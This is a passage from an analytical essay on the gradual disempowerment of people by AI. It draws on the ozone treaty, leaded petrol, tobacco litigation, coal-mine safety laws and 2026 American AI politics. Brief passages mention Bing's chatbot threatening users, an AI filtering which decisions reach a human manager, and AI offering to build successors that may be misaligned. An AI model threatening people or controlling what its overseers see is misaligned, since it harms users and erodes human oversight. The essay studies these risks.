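CFCs were themselves a substitute. Refrigerator makers adopted them partly because the alternatives could catch fire or poison people, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Spray cans later became their largest use. In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that the chlorine in CFCs endangered ozone. A 1971 estimate had linked a 1% loss of ozone to 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

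An executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer was "purely speculative". American shoppers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The 1978 ban then reduced production of CFC aerosols by nearly 95%. The ban caused little disruption because spray cans matter little to daily life and manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-on applicators or other propellant gases.

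Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change because they needed a new fluid that was safe in a kitchen and suited to the machinery. The large American producers began to look for one under pressure from the public and domestic rules. European governments resisted binding limits. Industry there warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs, and Imperial Chemical Industries, another of the largest producers, heavily influenced the British government.

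In 1985 a scientific paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. The next year DuPont endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions, although it still denied any imminent danger. According to Sunstein, the American industry apparently changed its position because it had made progress on substitutes, but the full reasons are unclear. Producers may have worried about their reputations, CFCs were not especially profitable, and American companies expected to do better than foreign ones in a market for replacements.

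Governments met in Montreal in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFCs by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal for a 95% cut and a European one for a freeze. In 1990 they agreed to phase out several CFCs. By then Imperial Chemical Industries also saw a commercial opportunity in their replacements.

For spray cans, substitutes came before the treaty. For refrigeration, producers had made progress by 1986, but the main replacement, a chlorine-free gas called HFC-134a, went on sale only in the early 1990s. The treaty gave producers a reason to finish the work, because it promised them an international market and included trade sanctions against countries that did not comply. DuPont had warned that, without broad participation, CFC production would move to countries outside the agreement. Governments could therefore act before a substitute was finished, but they had good reason to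 believe that industry could make one.

The new HFC gases do not destroy ozone, but they trap a lot of heat, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

American officials also supported the treaty because they expected its benefits to be many times its costs. The table gives the EPA's estimates at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | All parties follow the treaty | The United States acts alone |
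|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the benefits were about 170 times the costs with the treaty and 65 times the costs without it. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs.

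Sunstein also gives a rough estimate for the whole world from 1987 to 2060, based on a 1997 Canadian study. It puts the benefits at $1,131 billion and the costs at $235 billion, for a net gain of about $896 billion. That is less than the estimated gain for the United States alone, which makes little sense, but the two estimates cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, and either could be far off. Sunstein's point is that officials believed the treaty was a bargain, and no systematic analysis from the late 1980s suggested otherwise.

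Acting alone would have helped the United States for a while. Forecasters expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 with no controls, 10.4% if only the United States acted, and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, they expected it to shrink by 50% with no controls and 1.2% under the treaty. American action alone would have reduced the loss only to 49%, because other countries' emissions would have grown.

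### What a substitute for AI would have to keep

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and had no use for the chlorine in the cooling fluid, so chemists could remove the chlorine and keep the benefit. AI is different because a company that replaces its staff often wants to stop needing them, and that is also what reduces people's influence. Any substitute that keeps people necessary is likely to give up part of what the company is paying for.

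The table sets out three possible substitutes for AI that takes over people's work and decisions.

| Candidate | Benefit kept | Cost | Influence still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that complements workers | Skilled people do better and more varied work | Savings from employing fewer people | Influence that does not come from having a job |
| AI that advises while people decide | Analysis and forecasts | Time spent on human decisions | Control over which facts and options reach people |
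| AI delegates that represent individuals | The speed and skill of AI in each person's service | Building a trustworthy delegate for everyone | Leverage that comes from being needed |

### AI that complements workers

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Many useful technologies don't meet this definition. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, but if the price of the work falls far enough, she may earn less. A robot that installs cables makes her expertise in that task nearly worthless. A tool that lets less experienced people do her job helps them but gives her more competition.

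Only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker in this scheme. Fibre-optic networks, for example, gave electricians complicated new systems to plan, install and maintain. New tasks also raise labour's share of output, whereas automation lowers it. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

Acemoglu and colleagues use three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics to show how much a tool's effect on workers depends on its design. The first tells an untrained person exactly what to do, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's skills. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then handle rarer and harder faults. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experts to displace. All three help keep aircraft or spacecraft working, but the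 first makes mechanics less valuable.

Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will prove better at collaboration than automation in many more cases than not, because it makes mistakes. A system that replaces a person has to be nearly flawless, since nobody is there to catch its errors, but one that helps a person can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. A stethoscope, for example, improves a doctor's diagnosis without making it infallible.

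This argument becomes weaker as AI becomes more reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers are unsuited to full automation "at least at present". The new tasks created since 1940 went to people when no machine could do them, which makes that record less reassuring. An AI system might learn a new task before people have finished training for it. Even before AI can do that, new jobs that need little expertise could be short-lived. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and automation now threatens many of them.

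AI that complements workers is not yet the norm. Acemoglu and colleagues blame companies' incentives and an ideology in computer science. Leading firms, they argue, expect higher returns from automating expertise than from creating new tasks, while the ideology treats machines that exceed all human capabilities as the highest goal. They suggest changing the tax code, which they think favors investment in automation, along with public grants, stronger competition and more say for workers.

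The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, shares the wish for more equal outcomes but doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) adds that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effect on jobs, and that governments can rarely predict the result. The complaint about the definition is partly unfair, because Acemoglu and colleagues do define the term. But they also admit that most real technologies combine several of their categories, and that the tool for assisting mechanics could hurt experienced ones by letting novices compete with them. A regulator could test a gas for chlorine, but she might have to wait and see how employers used an AI tool before she knew whether it was pro-worker.

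Complementary AI would protect more human influence than the other candidates if it worked, because people would still earn wages and employers would still need them. But the woman in the earlier example, whose council reads only AI summaries of her letters, could have a well-paid job created by AI and still have no effect on what the council does.

### AI that advises while people decide

Advisory AI would address her problem more directly. The system could summarise residents' objections and predict a plan's effects, and the councillors would decide. This keeps much of AI's benefit wherever the analysis is the hard part.

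The main drawback is delay. A defender of the gradual disempowerment paper argued in an online discussion of it that waiting hours or weeks for people to make up their minds would be "organizational suicide" once AI could simulate their meetings in seconds. That is probably true of some decisions and not of others. Suppose a company's AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a manager can properly consider 20. If she must approve all of them, the company has to slow down fiftyfold or hire 49 more managers. If she decides only the 20 most important, the company loses little time, but someone has to choose those 20, and if the AI system does, it also controls which decisions she never sees.

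Greenblatt argues that people would ask AI for advice before giving up power. This argument does not require them to make every decision themselves. Another participant was torn about the argument, worrying that a system that satisfies people's preferences cannot give them wisdom they do not want. Someone who prefers not to question a cherished belief will get an adviser that does not challenge it. Developers could build advisers that challenge people, but they would then be deciding which of a person's preferences to override.

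### AI delegates that represent individuals

An AI delegate would go further and act for a person. It might read every planning proposal, object to those that would harm that person and negotiate with other residents' delegates. Greenblatt expects people who control organisations to have AI representatives like this. Delegates could preserve nearly all of AI's speed, since nobody would have to wait for a human decision.

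AI delegates would need to be loyal to the individual, and Kulveit's impression is that today's AI systems are not aligned with individual people and that nobody seriously aims for this. Delegates could also differ in quality. If a property developer can afford a far better one than the residents can, giving everyone a delegate might increase the developer's advantage.

Even loyal delegates might not be enough. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud argued that competition can still create a race to the bottom when everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned with them. A delegate can warn its owner that the race is bad for her but be unable to stop it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asks whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together. Its example is an arms race among small states that all have highly capable AI diplomats. The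 diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to commit to threats before their rivals do. States with weaker diplomats might also refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it later.

A delegate cannot replace the leverage its owner has when others need her. A worker can go on strike because her employer depends on her work. If AI does that work, her delegate can argue on her behalf, but she has nothing to withhold except perhaps money or a vote.

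### Whether keeping people in charge means losing

All three substitutes could fail if organisations that use them lose to those that do not. In the defender's two-team model, described earlier, a team that insists on keeping its people in charge loses.

Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and proposed a version with two AI companies instead. One company wants its AI systems to end up with power, and the other wants its people to end up with it. The companies are evenly matched on average, but either might start up to three months ahead.

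If developers have solved alignment, the owners of the second company can delegate the work and keep the power. Their AI system competes as hard as its rival and defers to them only about how to use the resources it wins. Greenblatt thinks this deference makes the company almost no less competitive, so it would have nearly a 50% chance of winning even if the winner took everything. Similarly, many ordinary shareholders have little idea what their companies do from day to day but still receive a share of the profits.

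If alignment is unsolved, the second company has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposes that it delays for a month and that the extra work has a 50% chance of success. The company then stays ahead only if it started with a lead of more than a month, which happens in a third of cases. Its chance of winning and keeping control is half of a third, or one in six, instead of one in two. Greenblatt regards this as a failure to align AI rather than gradual disempowerment, but the people concerned would lose their power either way.

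He thinks the main disagreement is whether keeping people in charge sets a team back once or repeatedly. The defender expects the choice to come up repeatedly. For instance, an AI system might offer to build a successor that would help its team survive but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. If the risks were independent, a team that accepted seven such offers would have less than an even chance that all seven successors were aligned. But each refusal might leave the team a little further behind.

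The size of a repeated penalty matters as much as its existence. In the table, two firms start with equal output, and only one keeps people in charge.

| Penalty for keeping people in charge | That firm's share of joint output after 20 years | Years until its share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 20% of output once, then grows as fast as its rival | 44% | Never |
| Grows at 8% a year while its rival grows at 10% | 41% | About 120 |
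| Grows at 10% a year while its rival grows at 30% | 3% | About 13 |

With a penalty of two percentage points a year, the faster firm has about 59% of joint output after 20 years. The slower firm is still a serious competitor, and a society would have decades to respond. With a penalty of 20 points, the faster firm has about 97%. The slower firm has still grown to nearly seven times its original size, so its owners are richer but have lost almost all their relative weight. This would be relative disempowerment, and it would take less time than any of the four earlier harms took to fall substantially once there was good evidence of them.

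The figures are based on the assumption that the slower firm survives, which may be too generous. Another participant in the discussion imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends half on a person and half on five AI workers, while its rival spends everything on ten AI workers. If a person and an AI worker produce the same amount, the rival produces two thirds more for the same money, and investors would probably prefer it. But if the person adds as much as five AI workers, for example by catching expensive mistakes, the two companies produce the same amount. The argument therefore depends on how much people add to the work of AI, which is an empirical question.

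*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern held for whole companies, human oversight would be an advantage at first and become a handicap as AI improved. However, the experiments involved older AI systems and mostly short tasks, such as classifying images, where nobody had to deal with the consequences of a mistake months later. There appears to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how much human control slows a company's growth, so nobody can say with confidence which row of the table is most accurate.

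Governments could reduce the competitive penalty for keeping people in charge of certain decisions by requiring every firm to do so. No firm would then gain by removing people from those decisions. The ozone treaty used trade sanctions to similar effect, and it offered poorer countries money and ten extra years before their cuts began. But the United States also expected to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if it acted alone. Sunstein contrasts this with climate change, where prominent analyses suggested that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States more than it gained. A government deciding whether to keep people in charge of AI has no estimate comparable to the EPA's for ozone, and if the penalty is large, acting alone could leave the country weaker than its rivals.

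## Who opposes correction

Some companies would probably fight a rule that made every firm keep people in charge of certain decisions, because they would lose a lot of business. Concentrated opposition delayed correction of the harms from leaded petrol and cigarettes for years, and reformers overcame it only with help from rival industries, courts and state governments.

### Why small groups out-organise large ones

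The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a small group with a lot at stake can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a safety rule would cost four companies $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $10 billion and the companies would lose $4 billion. A campaign for or against the rule would cost $50 million.

Any one of the companies would pay for the whole campaign against the rule, because blocking it saves that company $1 billion. The adults could fund a rival campaign for 25 cents each, but each knows that her 25 cents will not change the result and that she will get her $50 anyway if the others pay. The campaign against the rule is therefore funded, but the campaign for it may not be.

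A group member generally has reason to provide a shared benefit alone only if her share is worth more than the whole cost. Olson thought large groups usually had to force people to contribute, or offer members something outsiders could not have, such as cheap insurance.

Wilson's entrepreneurial politics covers the cases that Olson's theory explains least well, in which a scattered public defeats a few determined opponents. This kind of politics usually needs a campaigner, journalist or legislator to act for people who have not organised themselves. The table applies Wilson's four categories to AI.

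| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's category | Earlier example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial | Limits on lead in petrol | Safety audits for developers of the largest models |
| Many | A few | Client | Price supports for tobacco growers | Tax breaks for data centres |
| A few | A few | Interest-group | Safety rules in factories | Payments from AI companies to authors |
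| Many | Many | Majoritarian | State pensions | Keeping people in charge of certain decisions in every firm |

Most current proposals to regulate AI belong in the first row. A serious attempt to stop gradual disempowerment would belong largely in the last row, because customers and taxpayers would bear the cost through more expensive or slower services. Wilson thought majoritarian measures depended mainly on whether the public believed they were worth the cost. However, AI developers would also lose sales, so such a measure could face determined opposition from companies as well as a reluctant public.

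### How the tobacco and lead companies resisted

After studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies tried to make the evidence look unsettled. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how manufacturers paid for public statements in 1954 that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. The companies also supported research organisations that kept calling for more studies.

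The tobacco companies only needed the scientific argument to seem unresolved, which gave smokers a reason to put off quitting and legislators a reason to put off acting. After the first studies, Americans briefly smoked less, then smoked more than ever until the early 1960s.

When regulation came, the cigarette companies worked to keep it weak. From 1966, each American cigarette packet had to carry a one-line warning that smoking might be hazardous. The industry had lobbied for this in place of a stronger warning, and it opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The federal rule also overrode stronger efforts by the states. Bommasani and colleagues think tougher warnings would have had more effect on smoking.

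It is hard to say how many years the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt delayed correction. Smokers were addicted and advertising was everywhere, so many people would have sided with the industry even if it had been honest.

The lead industry had less need to create doubt because it paid for much of the research. For about forty years, the leading American authority on lead in the body was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold leaded petrol. He held that some lead in the body was natural and harmless, and that anyone who wanted restrictions should first prove harm. In 1965, Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been measuring lead to work out the age of the Earth, published a study that found Americans carried far more lead than was natural.

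### What overcame them

Carmakers did the most to end the lead industry's control over petrol, for their own reasons. General Motors had helped to found the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead compound added to petrol, and kept its share until 1962. In 1970 Congress ordered steep cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and General Motors decided to meet the new limits with catalytic converters. It then needed filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the converters. The EPA required many stations to stock it from July 1974, in time for the 1975 models.

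The lead companies now faced opponents as rich as they were, with as much to lose. Olson's collective action problem disappeared because the children who would benefit did not have to organise. New cars also needed unleaded petrol, so demand for leaded petrol shrank as people replaced their old cars.

No rival industry needed people to stop smoking. For about forty years, smokers who sued tobacco companies almost never won, partly because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1994, Mississippi sued the companies for what it had spent on treating poor smokers, so the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Other states followed. A state government had lawyers and a large bill of its own, which gave it the concentrated stake that an individual smoker lacked.

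Also in 1994, someone sent a university researcher thousands of pages of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Then Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, broke with the others and settled with several states. In 1997 it admitted that smoking causes cancer and agreed to hand over documents. In 1998 the four largest companies signed a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over its first 25 years at $200 to $240 billion. The settlement also ended most outdoor advertising and closed the industry's main research and lobbying bodies.

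These victories came late, after American smoking had already fallen a long way before any state sued. Much of that earlier decline came from people who quit and from measures that bypassed the industry's allies in government. In 1988, for example, Californians voted directly for a higher cigarette tax that paid for anti-smoking campaigns.

The settlement also gave the states a reason to want cigarette sales to continue, because the yearly payments rise and fall with sales. A government that taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs could end up in the same position, because it would lose revenue whenever it limited the companies' growth.

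### Whether the tobacco lesson applies to AI

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that industries facing regulation have repeatedly used a "Deny and Delay Playbook". Companies promote research that casts doubt on a risk, then tell the public that nobody knows enough to act. Casper and colleagues see this pattern in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and they worry that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" could have the same effect.

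To show the resemblance, they print three statements without naming the speakers and ask readers to guess which concern AI. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill, and the third is from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change.

The exercise shows that bad arguments for delay can sound like good ones, but it cannot show whether the letter about AI made a good or a bad one, because an honest sceptic would use much the same words. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp. They include Narayanan and Kapoor among those who ask for it, and the pair's argument that AI will diffuse slowly is clearly not an industry campaign.

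A stronger part of their argument concerns how evidence is produced. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the academics who study AI. Researchers tend to neglect effects on society because these are harder to measure than the behaviour of a single model. A government that waits for evidence may therefore wait longest to act on the harms that are hardest to study, such as a loss of human influence.

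Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which govern how they do it (like a requirement to print nutrition facts). They argue that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced systems, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

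Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a less combative argument. Governor Gavin Newsom of California commissioned their work after vetoing the safety bill. They conclude that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders should check it, because tobacco companies misled the public even when good evidence was available.

The agreement is notable because Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article by Bommasani and 16 others. They objected that five of its authors had business ties the article did not list. An update in October 2024 acknowledged that some affiliations were missing, without naming them.

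Some commenters on a draft of the California Report objected to comparing AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They argued that AI companies are more cooperative because they publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their systems and release some models openly. Bommasani and colleagues agree that the motives may differ and that many AI companies have called for transparency. They add that it remains to be seen whether the companies will keep their promises.

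The objection is fair but limited. Several AI companies have warned the public that their products might be catastrophic, which no tobacco company did in the 1950s. But the AI companies have been open mostly about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The California Report itself leaves out AI's effects on work.

Another difference favours AI companies. The tobacco industry had to create doubt about strong evidence, whereas doubt about gradual disempowerment is already reasonable, because nobody has measured it or shown that AI causes it. AI companies that wanted to delay a response would hardly need a campaign. The lesson about disclosure still applies, because these companies hold many of the records that could settle the question.

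### Who would resist limits on AI

AI companies and their suppliers have the most to lose from correction. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion in September 2026, according to unnamed sources in Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Neither revenue figure comes from published accounts. Investors who have funded these companies expect AI to do a great deal of work that people now do.

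Governments that taxed tobacco did not expect cigarettes to decide which country would be the most powerful, but President Trump has insisted that the United States must beat China in AI. His administration has often sided with companies against state regulation. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law. The state replaced it with a milder law before any court ruled.

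A Utah bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a committee of the state House without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

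The AI industry's main aim is a federal rule that overrides stricter state ones, similar to what tobacco companies won in the 1960s. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a technology trade association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, but it appeals to a government's self-interest more strongly than the tobacco industry usually could.

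So far the strategy has had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. The leading proposal in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November 2026 one of its two sponsors published an outline that would keep stricter state laws in place.

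More than a billion people also use AI, and many would object to losing a service that helps them with their work or answers their medical questions. Employers that have reorganised around it would also object. These users and employers have not yet formed a lobby because no one has asked them to give anything up.

### The November 2026 elections

AI companies' backers spent heavily on the 2026 US congressional elections, but they spent on both sides. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

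| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected by early November | 41 | 10 |

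*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money did not go towards elections.

The number of winning candidates a fund supported is weak evidence of its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that a fund can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who are sure to win. Candidates supported by the cryptocurrency industry's main fund won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also favoured safe seats.

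In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in the state. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost, which might have deterred other legislators from regulating AI. But the victory also hurt the winners, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

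Political spending also failed to buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and backed the state regulation that the group's donors opposed. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a linked fund put $4.8 million into the South Carolina Senate race, and its Republican candidate lost a seat that had looked safe.

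Olson's theory would not have predicted much public resistance. However, two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Data centres help explain this resistance because they give people with a vague worry about AI a specific building near their homes to oppose. Neighbours with a specific complaint can organise more easily than a whole nation can.

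The results reflected more than voters' views on AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Still, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

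Opponents of regulation still have a large advantage because blocking an American law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and the president can veto any bill that passes. A fund that lost most of its competitive races could still get what it wanted if a handful of senators refused to support regulation.

### Whether the opposition is stronger than tobacco's

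AI companies are about as few as the big tobacco companies were, but much richer. The 1998 settlement cost tobacco companies at most about $10 billion a year on average. Four technology companies planned more than 70 times that in capital spending for 2026. Even adjusted for inflation, a penalty the size of the tobacco settlement would probably not change what AI companies build.

AI companies are less politically united than tobacco manufacturers were. Tobacco manufacturers held a common position for about four decades before Liggett broke with it, while AI companies were funding opposing campaigns within a few years of ChatGPT's release. Reformers have allies inside the AI industry much earlier than they did in the tobacco industry.

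Support for AI is also broader than support for smoking was. Support for smoking shrank as smokers quit, but support for AI could grow, because each firm that comes to rely on it has a new reason to resist limits. Opposition to those limits may therefore be largest by the time the harm is plain. The exit poll does not remove this problem, because people can distrust an industry and still use its products every day. They give up very little by voting against a data centre, but would give up more under a rule that made their bank or council slower and more expensive.

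Opposition to correcting gradual disempowerment is therefore likely to come both from a few groups with a lot to lose and from much of the public. Societies have overcome the first kind of opposition before, which is some reassurance. The second kind is closer to the opposition to cutting fossil fuels, which rich companies lead but which also includes many people who drive cars or heat their homes.

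### What the companies disagree about

Splits between AI companies would help most if some of the companies wanted to preserve human influence, but their public disagreements are mainly about safety and speed. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

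Positions can differ even within a company. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, although OpenAI's president had helped fund the campaign for light regulation. Competition also limits what companies will promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

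A slower pace would give societies more time to notice a loss of influence, and outside evaluators could record how much work AI had taken over. But both sides of the industry still want to sell AI that does people's work. NDTV Profit describes the two political networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". Public First's candidates have championed laws on matters such as chatbots, nuclear risks and transparency. A company could comply with all of these laws and still help its customers replace most of their staff.

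Carmakers helped to end leaded petrol because their new cars could not run on it. No industry of similar wealth yet needs an economy that depends on human work. Trade unions and professions such as medicine and law come closest, since their members lose income directly when AI replaces them, and they already have staff, money and lobbyists. Olson would expect them to act before the rest of the public. But they would naturally protect their own members first. A doctors' association that kept AI from replacing doctors would preserve some human influence over medicine, but it would not help a resident whose council no longer reads her letters.

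## Whether the victims keep political voice

A doctors' association can stand up to a government partly because patients need doctors. Its members can also vote, lobby and sue, but people whose work nobody needs have those rights too. One worry about AI is that people would keep these formal rights but no longer provide the work, taxes and service that give governments a reason to respect those rights.

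### Voice and leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when a company, an association or a state starts to serve them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain.

Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it. Customers who switched to lorries did the railway little harm because the government covered its losses. An organisation with another source of money can ignore the people it serves. The customers who switched were also the ones most likely to complain, so the railway lost its critics when they left.

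Leverage is broader than exit, because people can withhold something without leaving. A striker stops work but means to keep her job, and a conscript who refuses an order stays in the army. Voice and leverage often go together, but some groups have had one without the other.

| | Much leverage | Little leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Can vote freely | American coal miners in 1969 | Retired people in a democracy |
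| Cannot vote freely | Polish shipyard workers in 1980 | American factory children in 1900 |

Polish workers had no free elections, but their strikes forced a communist government to recognise an independent trade union, Solidarity. Retired people have no work to withhold, yet democracies pay them pensions. If AI did most of the work, most adults in a democracy would be in much the same position as retired people, able to vote but with little work to withhold.

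### How American miners won safety laws

In November 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. Miners were also angry about black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, because few of those it disabled received compensation. In February 1969 about 40,000 West Virginia miners went on strike without their union leaders' approval and stayed out for about three weeks, until the state passed a law to compensate miners with the disease.

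Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act that December. It required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine, limited coal dust and paid benefits to miners disabled by black lung. President Nixon had considered a veto, and some miners walked out again before he signed it. A year later the Occupational Safety and Health Act extended federal safety rules to most private workplaces. It allowed workers to ask for an inspection and banned employers from punishing them for doing so.

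The miners had political voice because West Virginia's legislators needed their votes, and leverage because coal produced about half of America's electricity. They had this leverage even though machines had already cut the number of American coal miners from more than 400,000 in 1950 to fewer than 150,000, because the mines could not run without those who remained. Automation that removes most of the workers may therefore leave the rest with considerable power until the work can continue without them.

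Deaths in American coal mines fell from 260 in 1970 to 66 in 1990, although the number of miners rose slightly. Some of the improvement came from a shift to surface mining, which is safer. Better evidence that inspections work comes from California, where inspectors chose some workplaces at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones and found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%.

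Unions still seem to add to the protection miners get from the law. Alison Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, estimated that unionised underground mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries than comparable non-union mines between 1993 and 2010. The mines may differ in ways she could not measure, but unionised miners can probably report a danger with less fear of losing their jobs.

The safety laws also gave the miners some lasting influence. Inspectors now visit a mine whether or not anyone is on strike. This is some evidence that institutions can outlast the leverage that created them, although a government can still cut the number of inspectors or tell them to be lenient.

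### What women's votes changed

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, which allowed the economist Grant Miller to estimate the effects of women's suffrage. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), he compared changes in states that had just extended the vote with changes over the same years in states that had not.

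Legislators began to vote differently almost at once, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Much of the money paid for door-to-door campaigns to teach hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

The changes came suddenly after each suffrage law, and deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that states already improving public health were also quicker to let women vote. A general improvement in living standards would probably have reduced deaths from other causes too.

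Gaining the vote did not immediately make women's work more valuable, so the effect came from their political voice. Politicians may have responded mainly to how they expected women to vote. Congress funded health care for mothers and infants under the Sheppard-Towner Act in 1921, when many members feared that women would vote as a bloc. Women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the funding lapse in 1929.

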